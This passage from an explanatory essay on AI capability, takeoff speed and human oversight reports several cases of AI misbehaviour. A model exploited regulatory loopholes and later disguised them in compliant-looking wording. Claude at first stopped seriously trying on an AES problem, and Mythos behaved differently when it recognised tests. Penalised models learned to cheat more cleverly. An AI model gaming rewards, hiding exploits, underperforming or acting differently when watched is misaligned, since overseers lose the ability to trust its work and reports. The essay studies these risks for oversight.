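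The evidence for new methods comes from the strategies that matched nothing in the answer key. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, these made up 12.8 per cent of the strategies for the real regulations, 34.2 per cent for the planted loopholes and 32.6 per cent for the invented worlds. Liu and colleagues caution that such strategies need checking for feasibility, and no regulator has tested them, but one run suggests that some are realistic. In the environment for drug patents, the model first found a way to delay generic competitors repeatedly, which Congress stopped in 2003. It then found payments to rivals for staying out of the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Its later finds included moving patients to a slightly altered drug, which people had also thought of already. Bills in Congress would restrict this practice, but no federal statute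 yet prohibits it.

People could usually recognise what the strategies did. Two annotators each compared 100 strategies with patches from the answer key and agreed in 83 cases on whether the strategy used the loophole that the patch closed. When the researchers asked the model to critique its own strategies, it flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes as exploitative. It did well when a strategy raised an explicit legal or ethical issue, but often missed strategies that relied on vague procedures or on how several institutions interact.

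Other safeguards did little better. The model often refused when asked outright to find loopholes, but almost never when asked to maximise a score. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20 made the model take longer to find its first loophole but had little effect on how many it eventually found.

Longer training made the methods harder to recognise. When the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five environments, the model kept finding loopholes. Its later plans often worked the same way as earlier ones, but in wording that looked more compliant with the patches. Closing loopholes one at a time may therefore push a system from methods overseers would notice at once towards methods that someone has to explain to them. It is unknown how quickly this would happen outside a simulation. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence that the mechanism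 exists, and do not claim to have measured real economic damage.

### Attacks on ciphers

Cryptography offers better evidence of methods people had missed, because specialists have spent years looking for weaknesses in the same ciphers and publishing what they find. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described two attacks found with the model Claude Mythos Preview, each using about $100,000 of computing.

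One attack was on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. Mythos found and checked the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would make an attack possible, but had not settled whether anyone could find one. One AI agent working on the problem dismissed the idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it.

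For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to restore its security, which removed much of its appeal. Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. The designers withdrew it within about a day of the public announcement, according to a report carried by fast-feed. The attack is grade 2, and specialists, who had demonstration code they could run, understood it within weeks at most.

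The other attack was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES-128 scrambles a message in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos improved the best known attack on seven rounds. One stage of the earlier attack had to try 256 possible values in turn. Mythos devised a way of labelling intermediate results that gave the same label whichever value was correct, so the attacker no longer had to guess. The new calculation took more computation, but further savings made the whole attack 200 to 800 times faster. Nobody could run it in practice, because it still requires the attacker to obtain the encryption of about 2^105 chosen messages.

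Mythos found this attack in a week. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, and the company's researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to judge it. Mythos also found an attack on 13 rounds of another cipher, LEA, that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The researchers were much more confident in this attack, even though they had not finished analysing it, because they could pick a random key and watch the attack recover it.

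When an AI system reports that it has found nothing, it may not have tried hard enough, as happened in the early AES runs. Claude at first declined to work seriously on the problem because it thought improvement was impossible, and it wrote in one message that "there's nothing easy to find". A researcher told it to look for genuinely new ideas and rejected its attempts to switch to another cipher. Days later it had the improved attack. Anyone who had accepted the first report would have wrongly concluded that the best published attack could not be improved.

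### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data using problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's standards for resisting quantum computers depend on it, ML-KEM for setting up shared encryption keys and ML-DSA for signing messages. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind both. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic credits unreleased Claude models with the results and says the results have no practical consequences for current security systems.

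Outside experts agreed. On 16 November, Anthropic had shown its results to several members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel that MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes as 21 independent cryptographers. The panel published an initial assessment two weeks later. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) summarises it as finding that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. (NPR gives the same number as a count of quantum bits, the units of a quantum computer's memory.) The best attacks already known need far less computation than the new one, and they are also impractical.

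The algorithm can be a theoretical advance and still fail in practice because of how its running time grows. For certain ways of enlarging the problem, the running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size *n* but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^*n*. In an invented example, an old attack takes 2^*n* steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ *n*)^4). At *n* = 256, log₂ *n* is 8, so the new attack takes 2^4096 steps and the old one takes 2^256. They take the same number of steps at *n* = 65,536, and beyond that the new attack's advantage grows rapidly. Cryptographers call an algorithm "galactic" when its advantage appears only at sizes nobody will ever use, and the panel applied the word to this attack.

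ML-KEM and ML-DSA also reach higher security levels by building their lattices from more blocks of a fixed size, *n* = 256, whereas the attack gains its advantage when the blocks get larger. The panel still expects people to improve the attack soon, and considers it an open question whether improvements could reduce the computation needed to break the real standards. Anthropic says its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which both standards use, has fallen. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

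Experts had not foreseen the result but could follow it once they had it, so this is another grade 2 method. One of three independent researchers who reviewed the main paper told NPR that "as a theoretical matter this does come as a surprise" (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Part of the checking did not depend on human judgement, because the release includes a version of the main claims in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof (Root.cz, *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*).

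Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When* that checking a proof does not settle what the theorem means for security. The panel's most useful work on that question was estimating the resources the attack would need at the sizes people use. Nobody can confirm the estimate by experiment. Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, says in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target do not exist yet.

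Claims of this kind from human researchers need the same scrutiny. In April 2024, a researcher claimed a much stronger quantum attack on lattice problems. Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, reports that two experts independently found a fatal bug in its ninth step on 18 April, and that the researcher did not know how to fix it. Experts can therefore catch a serious mistake in a long and unfamiliar argument within weeks. The November papers had been public for only a few days when the panel's first assessment and the press coverage appeared, so other experts had barely begun to test them.

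### The findings that remain undisclosed

On 2 December, the US government revealed in two statements that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. In its own statement, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries, alongside concerns about quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The NSA also signed a calmer joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In that statement, quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the three agencies said they did not regard the new AI capabilities as "an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography.

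Both statements can be true, since a threat may be significant without being immediate or widespread. They also had different audiences. The NSA advised organisations that run national security systems to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix at once. The agencies addressed the joint statement to industry and the public, and still called for faster upgrades because they expect criminals and foreign adversaries to obtain similar AI capabilities.

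Neither the affected systems nor the methods have been disclosed. The Paypers (2026) notes that the joint statement does not identify the cryptography concerned, although the agencies assessed it with the technology companies. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had received a briefing. In an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, he calls the matter "a big deal" and says he cannot give all the details yet. In their own joint statement, the companies support moving to NIST's post-quantum standards.

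Without a description of the methods, outsiders cannot place them on the scale. They also cannot tell how long the people who received the details took to understand them, or how much of that assessment AI systems did. Secrecy may be justified while organisations repair their systems, but meanwhile everyone else has to trust the agencies and companies, whether the methods are simple or obscure.

### Looking for a case of the third grade

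In the week of the NSA's warning, Zvi Mowshowitz argued in his newsletter thezvi that AI systems will gain abilities nobody had considered, only some of which will seem obvious in hindsight. The cases so far give good evidence that there will be such abilities, but much less evidence that some of them will not seem obvious in hindsight.

To document a grade 3 case, someone would have to show that competent reviewers cannot tell that a method works, even with time to study all of it, and show by other means that it does. Without that other evidence, the method might simply be a mistake.

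The clearest example comes from chess endings, though exhaustive calculation found it rather than a learning system. Programs have solved every chess position with seven or fewer pieces by working backwards from the final positions, and some of the forced wins they found take more than 500 moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through a shorter win of this kind and concluded that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than a beginner does. A strong player can see the whole sequence and still be unable to explain why most of the early moves help. People accept that the sequence works because the search covered every possibility and because anyone who defends the position against the program will lose.

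No public case from 2026 is grade 3 for experts, but some are close to it for everyone else. The two Anthropic researchers could not understand the AES attack until they had studied the field. An official deciding whether to change a department's encryption plans could not have evaluated the lattice papers in the time available, and had to rely on the panel of cryptographers. Relying on experts works as long as enough people understand the subject and have time to review each result.

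The known cases also come mostly from settings where new methods are easier to recognise. Games, simulated regulations and ciphers have explicit rules and give feedback on each attempt, which lets a program search for methods and helps people check the results. Attempts to influence people and long-term strategies can rarely be tested this way. If an AI system found an obscure way to change people's minds, they might believe they had changed their minds for their own reasons, and nobody would record a surprising method. The lack of documented grade 3 cases is therefore fairly reassuring about ciphers, where experts look hard and can often test what they find, but much less so about persuasion.

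## What the speed of a takeoff adds

The chess argument depends on how much better the program plays than the spectator, so Deep Blue would have been just as hard to predict if IBM had taken fifty years to build it. The speed of a takeoff is how fast an AI's ability rises. Unforeseen methods require only a high enough level of ability, so they would turn up in a slow takeoff too.

Speed matters because people take time to understand what they see. Anthropic's two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the attack on seven-round AES, and a fast takeoff would often give overseers much less time.

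### What overseers lose when progress is fast

In a faster takeoff, reviewers have less time to examine a system before its successor arrives. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) published a review on 8 May, which found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. By then Anthropic had Mythos, a more capable model that the report did not cover.

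Reports for governments go out of date in the same way. The first International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025. By October its writers had to publish an early update, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In the meantime, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5 to about 25 per cent.

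Fast progress also leaves fewer chances to learn from small failures. Suppose a minor but revealing incident happens every four months. If AI ability doubles every eight months, overseers see two incidents per doubling and can fix something after each. If it doubles every month, it grows sixteenfold between incidents, and the next one may not be minor. Paul Christiano, in an interview that thezvi summarises, says humanity might struggle to recover from an incident like the Hugging Face attack if it involved a much later model, which he calls GPT-10.

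Each reviewer would have more to read as well. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 AI agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, would together write roughly 10^12 tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time could read about 10^8 words in that time. If the number of agents grew in line with the world's AI computing capacity, which has been doubling every seven months, the ratio of tokens written to words read would rise from about ten thousand to about a million in four years.

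Reviewers do not have to read everything, just as auditors do not check every receipt, but another AI system would probably choose what they read. A slow takeoff could eventually involve just as many agents, but it would give developers more time to train reviewers and test the tools that select material for them.

Finally, methods of checking go out of date. A developer might test a chain-of-thought monitor on this year's models, but if next year's models do less of their reasoning in words, the monitor could miss things it used to catch. Lermen cites experiments with models that reason in internal numbers, and suggests that AI systems doing research might adopt such designs because they are more efficient.

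### How much changes during a review

Suppose that a review takes *R* months and that the measured ability of AI systems doubles every *D* months. During the review, ability grows by a factor of

2^(*R*/*D*)

METR measures a model's ability by the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete in 50% of attempts. METR's older estimate of the doubling time, *D*, was seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a discussion of METR's 2026 update, explains that the trend since 2024 is much faster and that METR had already suggested a doubling time of three to five months for this period. In the table, a *D* of four months represents the recent trend, and one month is an invented figure for a very fast takeoff.

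| Doubling time *D* | Growth during a six-month review | Growth during an eleven-week review | Time for ability to grow by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times | 4.1 months |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 1.6 times | 2.3 months |
| 1 month | 64 times | 5.8 times | 18 days |

If the pace of progress doubles, *D* halves and the growth factor over a review is squared. Growth over a six-month review would be 2.8-fold if *D* stayed at four months, but 8-fold if *D* fell to two months.

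Only the ratio of *R* to *D* matters, so reviewers can make up for a shorter *D* by working faster. If *D* fell from four months to one, a six-month review would have to be finished in about six and a half weeks to fall no further behind than before. Reviewers would be strongly tempted to have AI systems do the reading, so a fast takeoff would increase people's reliance on AI-based analysis even where they could have done the work themselves.

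Overseers care here about how unfamiliar a system's methods are, and task length measures that only indirectly. A model may manage longer tasks because it makes fewer careless mistakes, not because it uses new methods, while a small gain in ability could make a new kind of method possible. Surprises therefore need not increase 64-fold when task length does, but a review would still describe a system far weaker than those in use when the review was published.

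### How AI research could speed itself up

The usual explanation of how a fast takeoff could happen is that AI systems take over AI research and each improvement helps produce the next. Lermen traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about it in 1965.

Lermen's simple model of this loop lets *C* stand for the ability of AI systems to do AI research, and assumes that *C* improves at a rate proportional to itself:

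d*C*/d*t* = *kC*

Ability then grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. But AI progress is already roughly exponential, even with people directing the research. Computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, and better algorithms have been halving the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Together, by Lermen's calculation, they double "effective compute" every 3.7 months. So exponential growth alone does not imply that progress will get faster than it is now.

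A slightly more general equation shows what would make it faster:

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*^φ

Here φ measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress, after allowing for everything that slows it. Each doubling of ability takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, the lengths of the next few depend on φ as follows.

- If φ = 1, every doubling takes four months.
- If φ = 1.5, the doublings take 4, 2.8, 2 and 1.4 months.
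- If φ = 0.5, they take 4, 5.7, 8 and 11.3 months.

The loop accelerates only if doubling the systems' research ability more than doubles the rate at which that ability improves. Lermen lists several things that could prevent this: experiments take time to run, data and chips are limited, and new ideas get harder to find. Some limit would have to apply eventually, because with φ = 1.5 the equation implies infinitely many doublings in less than fourteen months, which is impossible.

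In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the overall pace of progress.

1. Better software is one input into AI capabilities, and computing power for training is another. To double the overall pace through software alone, software would have to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.
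2. Researchers' labour is one input into better software, and computing power for experiments is another. If the two matter equally, and the computing power does not grow any faster, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the necessary speed-up is higher still, perhaps ten times.

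The third step also explains how the loop could fade. The human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to hold progress at the new pace. If new models stopped adding to that contribution, progress would slow again. Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain and notes that it is close to what Anthropic's staff report about themselves. METR gives those reports little weight.

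### The evidence in late 2026

In spring 2026, Todd thought that an acceleration might have begun but that it was too early to tell. Mythos was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute could have explained it.

The best evidence since then comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR examined internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. In its report of 5 November, quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

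Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as it had earlier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index is a good measure, progress has fairly clearly accelerated, though the rate may not have doubled. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which answers Todd's main doubt. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty.

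METR cautions that the index used in its estimate may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because helping individuals work faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

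Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepts that removing them makes METR's work harder to check. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The blogger invertedpassion warns in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026) that this gave the company a reason to project an acceleration. METR does not accept payment for its work, but it depends on developers for access.

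*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's account of its own pace changed within a few months. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In August, the company reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the private version of that report and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to assess them.

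Some critics also attribute Anthropic's progress to rapidly growing spending on computing power, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity. METR ruled out only faster growth in the compute used for training, and a company also spends heavily on experiments and on running AI assistants, so METR and the critics could both be right. The essay itself argues that people in the debate confuse two things. The first is using a technology in its own production, which is common. The second is AI controlling the development of its successors with little human oversight, which the essay agrees would be dangerous. METR's findings are closer to the first, since Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and does little fully autonomous work, although METR sees signs that this may soon change.

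Even if METR is right that the pace doubled over the past year, progress could have sped up once, when AI assistants became good enough to be useful, and then continued at a steady rate. To show that the loop is accelerating, with φ above 1, researchers would need to see the doubling times keep shrinking. The estimate of the pace rose from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9 once METR added newer unreleased models, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

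### Christiano's change of forecast

In 2018, when Christiano proposed his test for telling slow takeoffs from fast ones, he argued that a slow takeoff was more likely. By November 2026 he had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was warning of a much faster takeoff in the Hinton Lectures, three public lectures in Toronto. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published a week after the first lecture, he estimates a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down.

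Christiano's one-year scenario would probably count as a fast takeoff by his own test. World output grows by about 3 per cent a year, or 13 per cent over four years. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and soon doubled world output within a single year, output would not have doubled over any four-year period before that. Christiano told Patel that the most obvious mistake in his past predictions was to underestimate how fast AI would progress.

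Part of his reasoning is an analogy with mathematics. He argued that AI produced more progress in mathematics in October than people had seen in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He accepts that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but it attracts far more investment. He cited a benchmark of roughly ten-hour freelance jobs. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that AI systems completed fewer than 2 per cent of these jobs acceptably a year earlier and about 40 per cent by November.

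Within two months, Christiano raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from 50 per cent to about two thirds, based on data he calls low-confidence. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year at 4 per cent, and by November he was describing the risk over the next year as closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. In the first lecture, he said that he had no quantitative model and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion.

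METR's report was one of the two main reasons he gave for changing his mind, along with AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science. Many others were reacting to the same report, so their agreement is not independent evidence. They also had good reason to react, since Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

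Other forecasts leave more time. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement had not happened and was not inevitable. Nobody can yet say with confidence which forecast is right, but a reviewer planning six months of work can no longer assume AI systems will be much the same when the work ends.

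### Whether a slow takeoff would be enough

A slow takeoff would give overseers more time to learn from mistakes. They could study many small failures and improve their checks before the next generation of systems arrived. Engineers have made many dangerous technologies safer this way, which is a good reason to prefer a slow takeoff. But it would not necessarily remove the problem, because people learn from failures only if the failures are visible and someone is looking for them.

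Companies can miss even large changes in their own work. Zinner reports that Anthropic, in its 2 November filing, disclosed that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. Lermen also cites research on other kinds of automation, which found that people double-check less once the first few results turn out to be correct. A long run of clean reports in a slow takeoff could make reviewers less careful just as the systems became more capable.

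Some failures may stay hidden however long people wait. Lermen describes tests of Mythos in which the model said it might be in a test in about 1 per cent of transcripts, while tools that read its internal activity detected that awareness in 29 per cent. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, repeating the test for another year will not show how it behaves elsewhere. Correcting a model can also make its failures harder to see, because, Christiano says, a model penalised for cheating sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

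Extra time is therefore most useful when developers use it to find failures that are hard to notice. Anthropic's policy includes a plan of this kind, called "eyes on everything". The company would record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by its staff or its AI systems.

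## Judging analysis that one could not have produced

Even if AI systems search every record a company keeps, people still have to judge what the search returns. They often judge work they could not have done themselves, and for some kinds of work they can be almost certain that their judgment is correct.

### When checking is easier than producing

Someone looking for the two prime factors of 8,633 by dividing by each prime in turn will succeed on the 24th prime, 89. Someone who already has the factors can check them with one multiplication, 89 × 97. The gap widens quickly for larger numbers. If the factors have twice as many digits, multiplying them by the school method takes about four times as much work, but the number of trial divisions is roughly squared.

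A mathematician can also use the proof checker Lean to check a formal proof they could never have found. They have to trust Lean and understand the statement of the theorem, but they do not have to follow the argument. Some code is just as easy to check. If a function accepts only 256 different inputs, a programmer can try them all and compare each output with the correct one.

In these cases a wrong answer fails the check, no matter who produced it or how. A weak judge can therefore accept work from a strong analyst without trusting the analyst. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, explains this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between how people discover a claim and how they justify it. The chemist August Kekulé claimed to have found the structure of benzene in a dream, but that did not matter to chemists who had other evidence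 for the structure. In a DeepMind project on knot theory, a neural network found patterns that suggested new conjectures. Nobody could follow the network's reasoning, but mathematicians did not need to because they proved the conjectures.

Several of the most successful AI research systems depend on checks of this kind. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of FunSearch, which runs every program its language model proposes and uses the results to decide which to keep. The paper ranks the kinds of evidence that can support an AI system's claim, with formal verifiers first, followed by tests that run code and by physical experiments. Human judgement and a model's own opinion are near the bottom.

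### Where an exact check stops

An exact check tests a precise statement, which may not be the one people wanted tested. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with school algebra. The theorem is that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factorised *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). At *x* = 0 the faulty version gives −1, but *p*(0) is 1.

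When asked to write the faulty argument in Lean, ChatGPT produced a different proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true, but anyone who took the Lean proof as evidence that the written proof was correct would have been misled.

The same problem affects a much more important proof. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, and published a paper and a Lean version of the proof. One lemma in the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs *m* + 5. Elsewhere, Bastounis and colleagues found a Lean estimate that differs from the paper's and rests on a different argument.

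They do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. People therefore have strong evidence that the theorem is true, but they cannot use the Lean code to verify the paper they would read to understand why.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the containment theorem, this result concerns the worst case, and people can still compare a particular text with its Lean translation. *Unit* (2026) describes a proof checker designed to make that comparison easier by showing where a formal proof uses each lemma and definition.

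Even so, Lean lets readers skip hundreds of pages of proof if they read the theorem and its definitions carefully. They need to read these because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Similarly, the evolved sorting routine that returned an empty list passed its test because the test didn't fully specify what a sorting routine should do.

Another weakness of tests is that they rarely cover every possible input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second. Programmers therefore test a small sample, and a system that can guess which inputs are in it could write code that works only on those inputs.

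Barak and Edelman point out that there may be no reliable way to check a long-term plan before people carry it out. A five-year plan to keep a company's future models honest may look sensible to every reviewer and still fail in its fourth year because of something nobody considered.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some tasks in the study of AI behaviour are crisp, meaning they have clear criteria for success, and others are fuzzy, meaning the quality of an answer is a matter of judgement. One crisp task is improving a monitor so that it catches more of the attacks in a labelled set of transcripts without raising more false alarms. Anyone can calculate the score, though someone must first label the transcripts correctly.

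Writing a fair account of what an agent did is a fuzzy task. No formula could have detected that an analysis agent had failed to call a misleading description deceptive, but the Hugging Face investigators knew the facts and recognised the omission. People make mistakes on such tasks, but they usually do better with more time and more readers.

A hard-to-supervise fuzzy task is one where human judgement is systematically wrong. An example is deciding whether a model behaves well in tests only because it recognises them. Tools that read Mythos's internal activity detected awareness of being tested far more often than it appeared in the transcripts. People who relied on the transcripts would have underestimated the problem, however many they read.

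A simple formula shows why. Suppose *n* reviewers each estimate the same quantity. Their estimates share a bias *b*, and each also has an independent random error with variance σ². The average of their estimates has an expected squared error of

*b*² + σ²/*n*

Adding reviewers reduces the variance of their combined judgment but not its bias. Better tools can reduce the bias, so a task that is hard to supervise today may become an ordinary fuzzy task later.

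Research on making models safer probably contains more hard-to-supervise tasks than research on making them more capable. If a new training method makes a model more capable, the model will eventually score higher or earn more money. If a method is supposed to make a model more honest, its developers will see fewer lies whether the model has become more honest or better at hiding its lies.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

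Mathematics ought to be one of the easiest subjects in which to rely on AI, because almost any finished proof can be checked exactly. In August, OpenAI published the 249-page *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each of the ten results came with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts from an unreleased model. They form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

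This time, only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results had none. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and admitted that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors. It promised to fix problems quickly and keep the earlier versions public.

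The first corrections came within a day. A wrong sign had undermined one manuscript's argument, along with a construction that two others borrowed from it, so OpenAI withdrew all three. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs and others to correct or clarify their claims, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Reports disagree about who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, citing Scientific American.

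OpenAI withdrew or revised the 17 manuscripts in the first day. They are about 2 per cent of the total, so at least that share had mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports a separate check in which OSVerify, an AI system for checking proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, including one on the four-dimensional Kakeya problem in geometry. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most of the results in the October release would probably turn out to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

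Most of the checking has not been done yet. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results. The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

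Poor writing makes analysis slower to judge. One mathematician tried to read the model's claimed solution to one of his favourite problems. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown the paper straight in the bin, according to a colleague's account in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Yet Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford counts dozens of results in the release as remarkable, according to *De la pure folie*. Both can be right, because a nearly unreadable paper may still contain a true and important theorem.

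Some researchers are using the manuscripts before anyone has settled whether they are correct. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) extracts new lemmas and proof techniques from 38 of the families and leaves their validity for later study. This is a reasonable way to look for ideas, but the sign error shows the risk of building on them too early.

Even a perfect Lean proof would not show that a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found solutions already in the literature. The person who maintains the list had marked the problems "open" because he did not know of a solution. He could correct the claim at once, but no single person can do that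 for most claims of novelty.

Expert review has therefore worked, in that people have found real mistakes and OpenAI has corrected them, but it has been much slower than the model is at producing papers. Since October, the company has also asked outsiders to accept a claim without seeing the proof. On 26 October, it said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof from other experts while a committee of five physicists checks whether it is correct.

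### Two studies that the original researchers rejected

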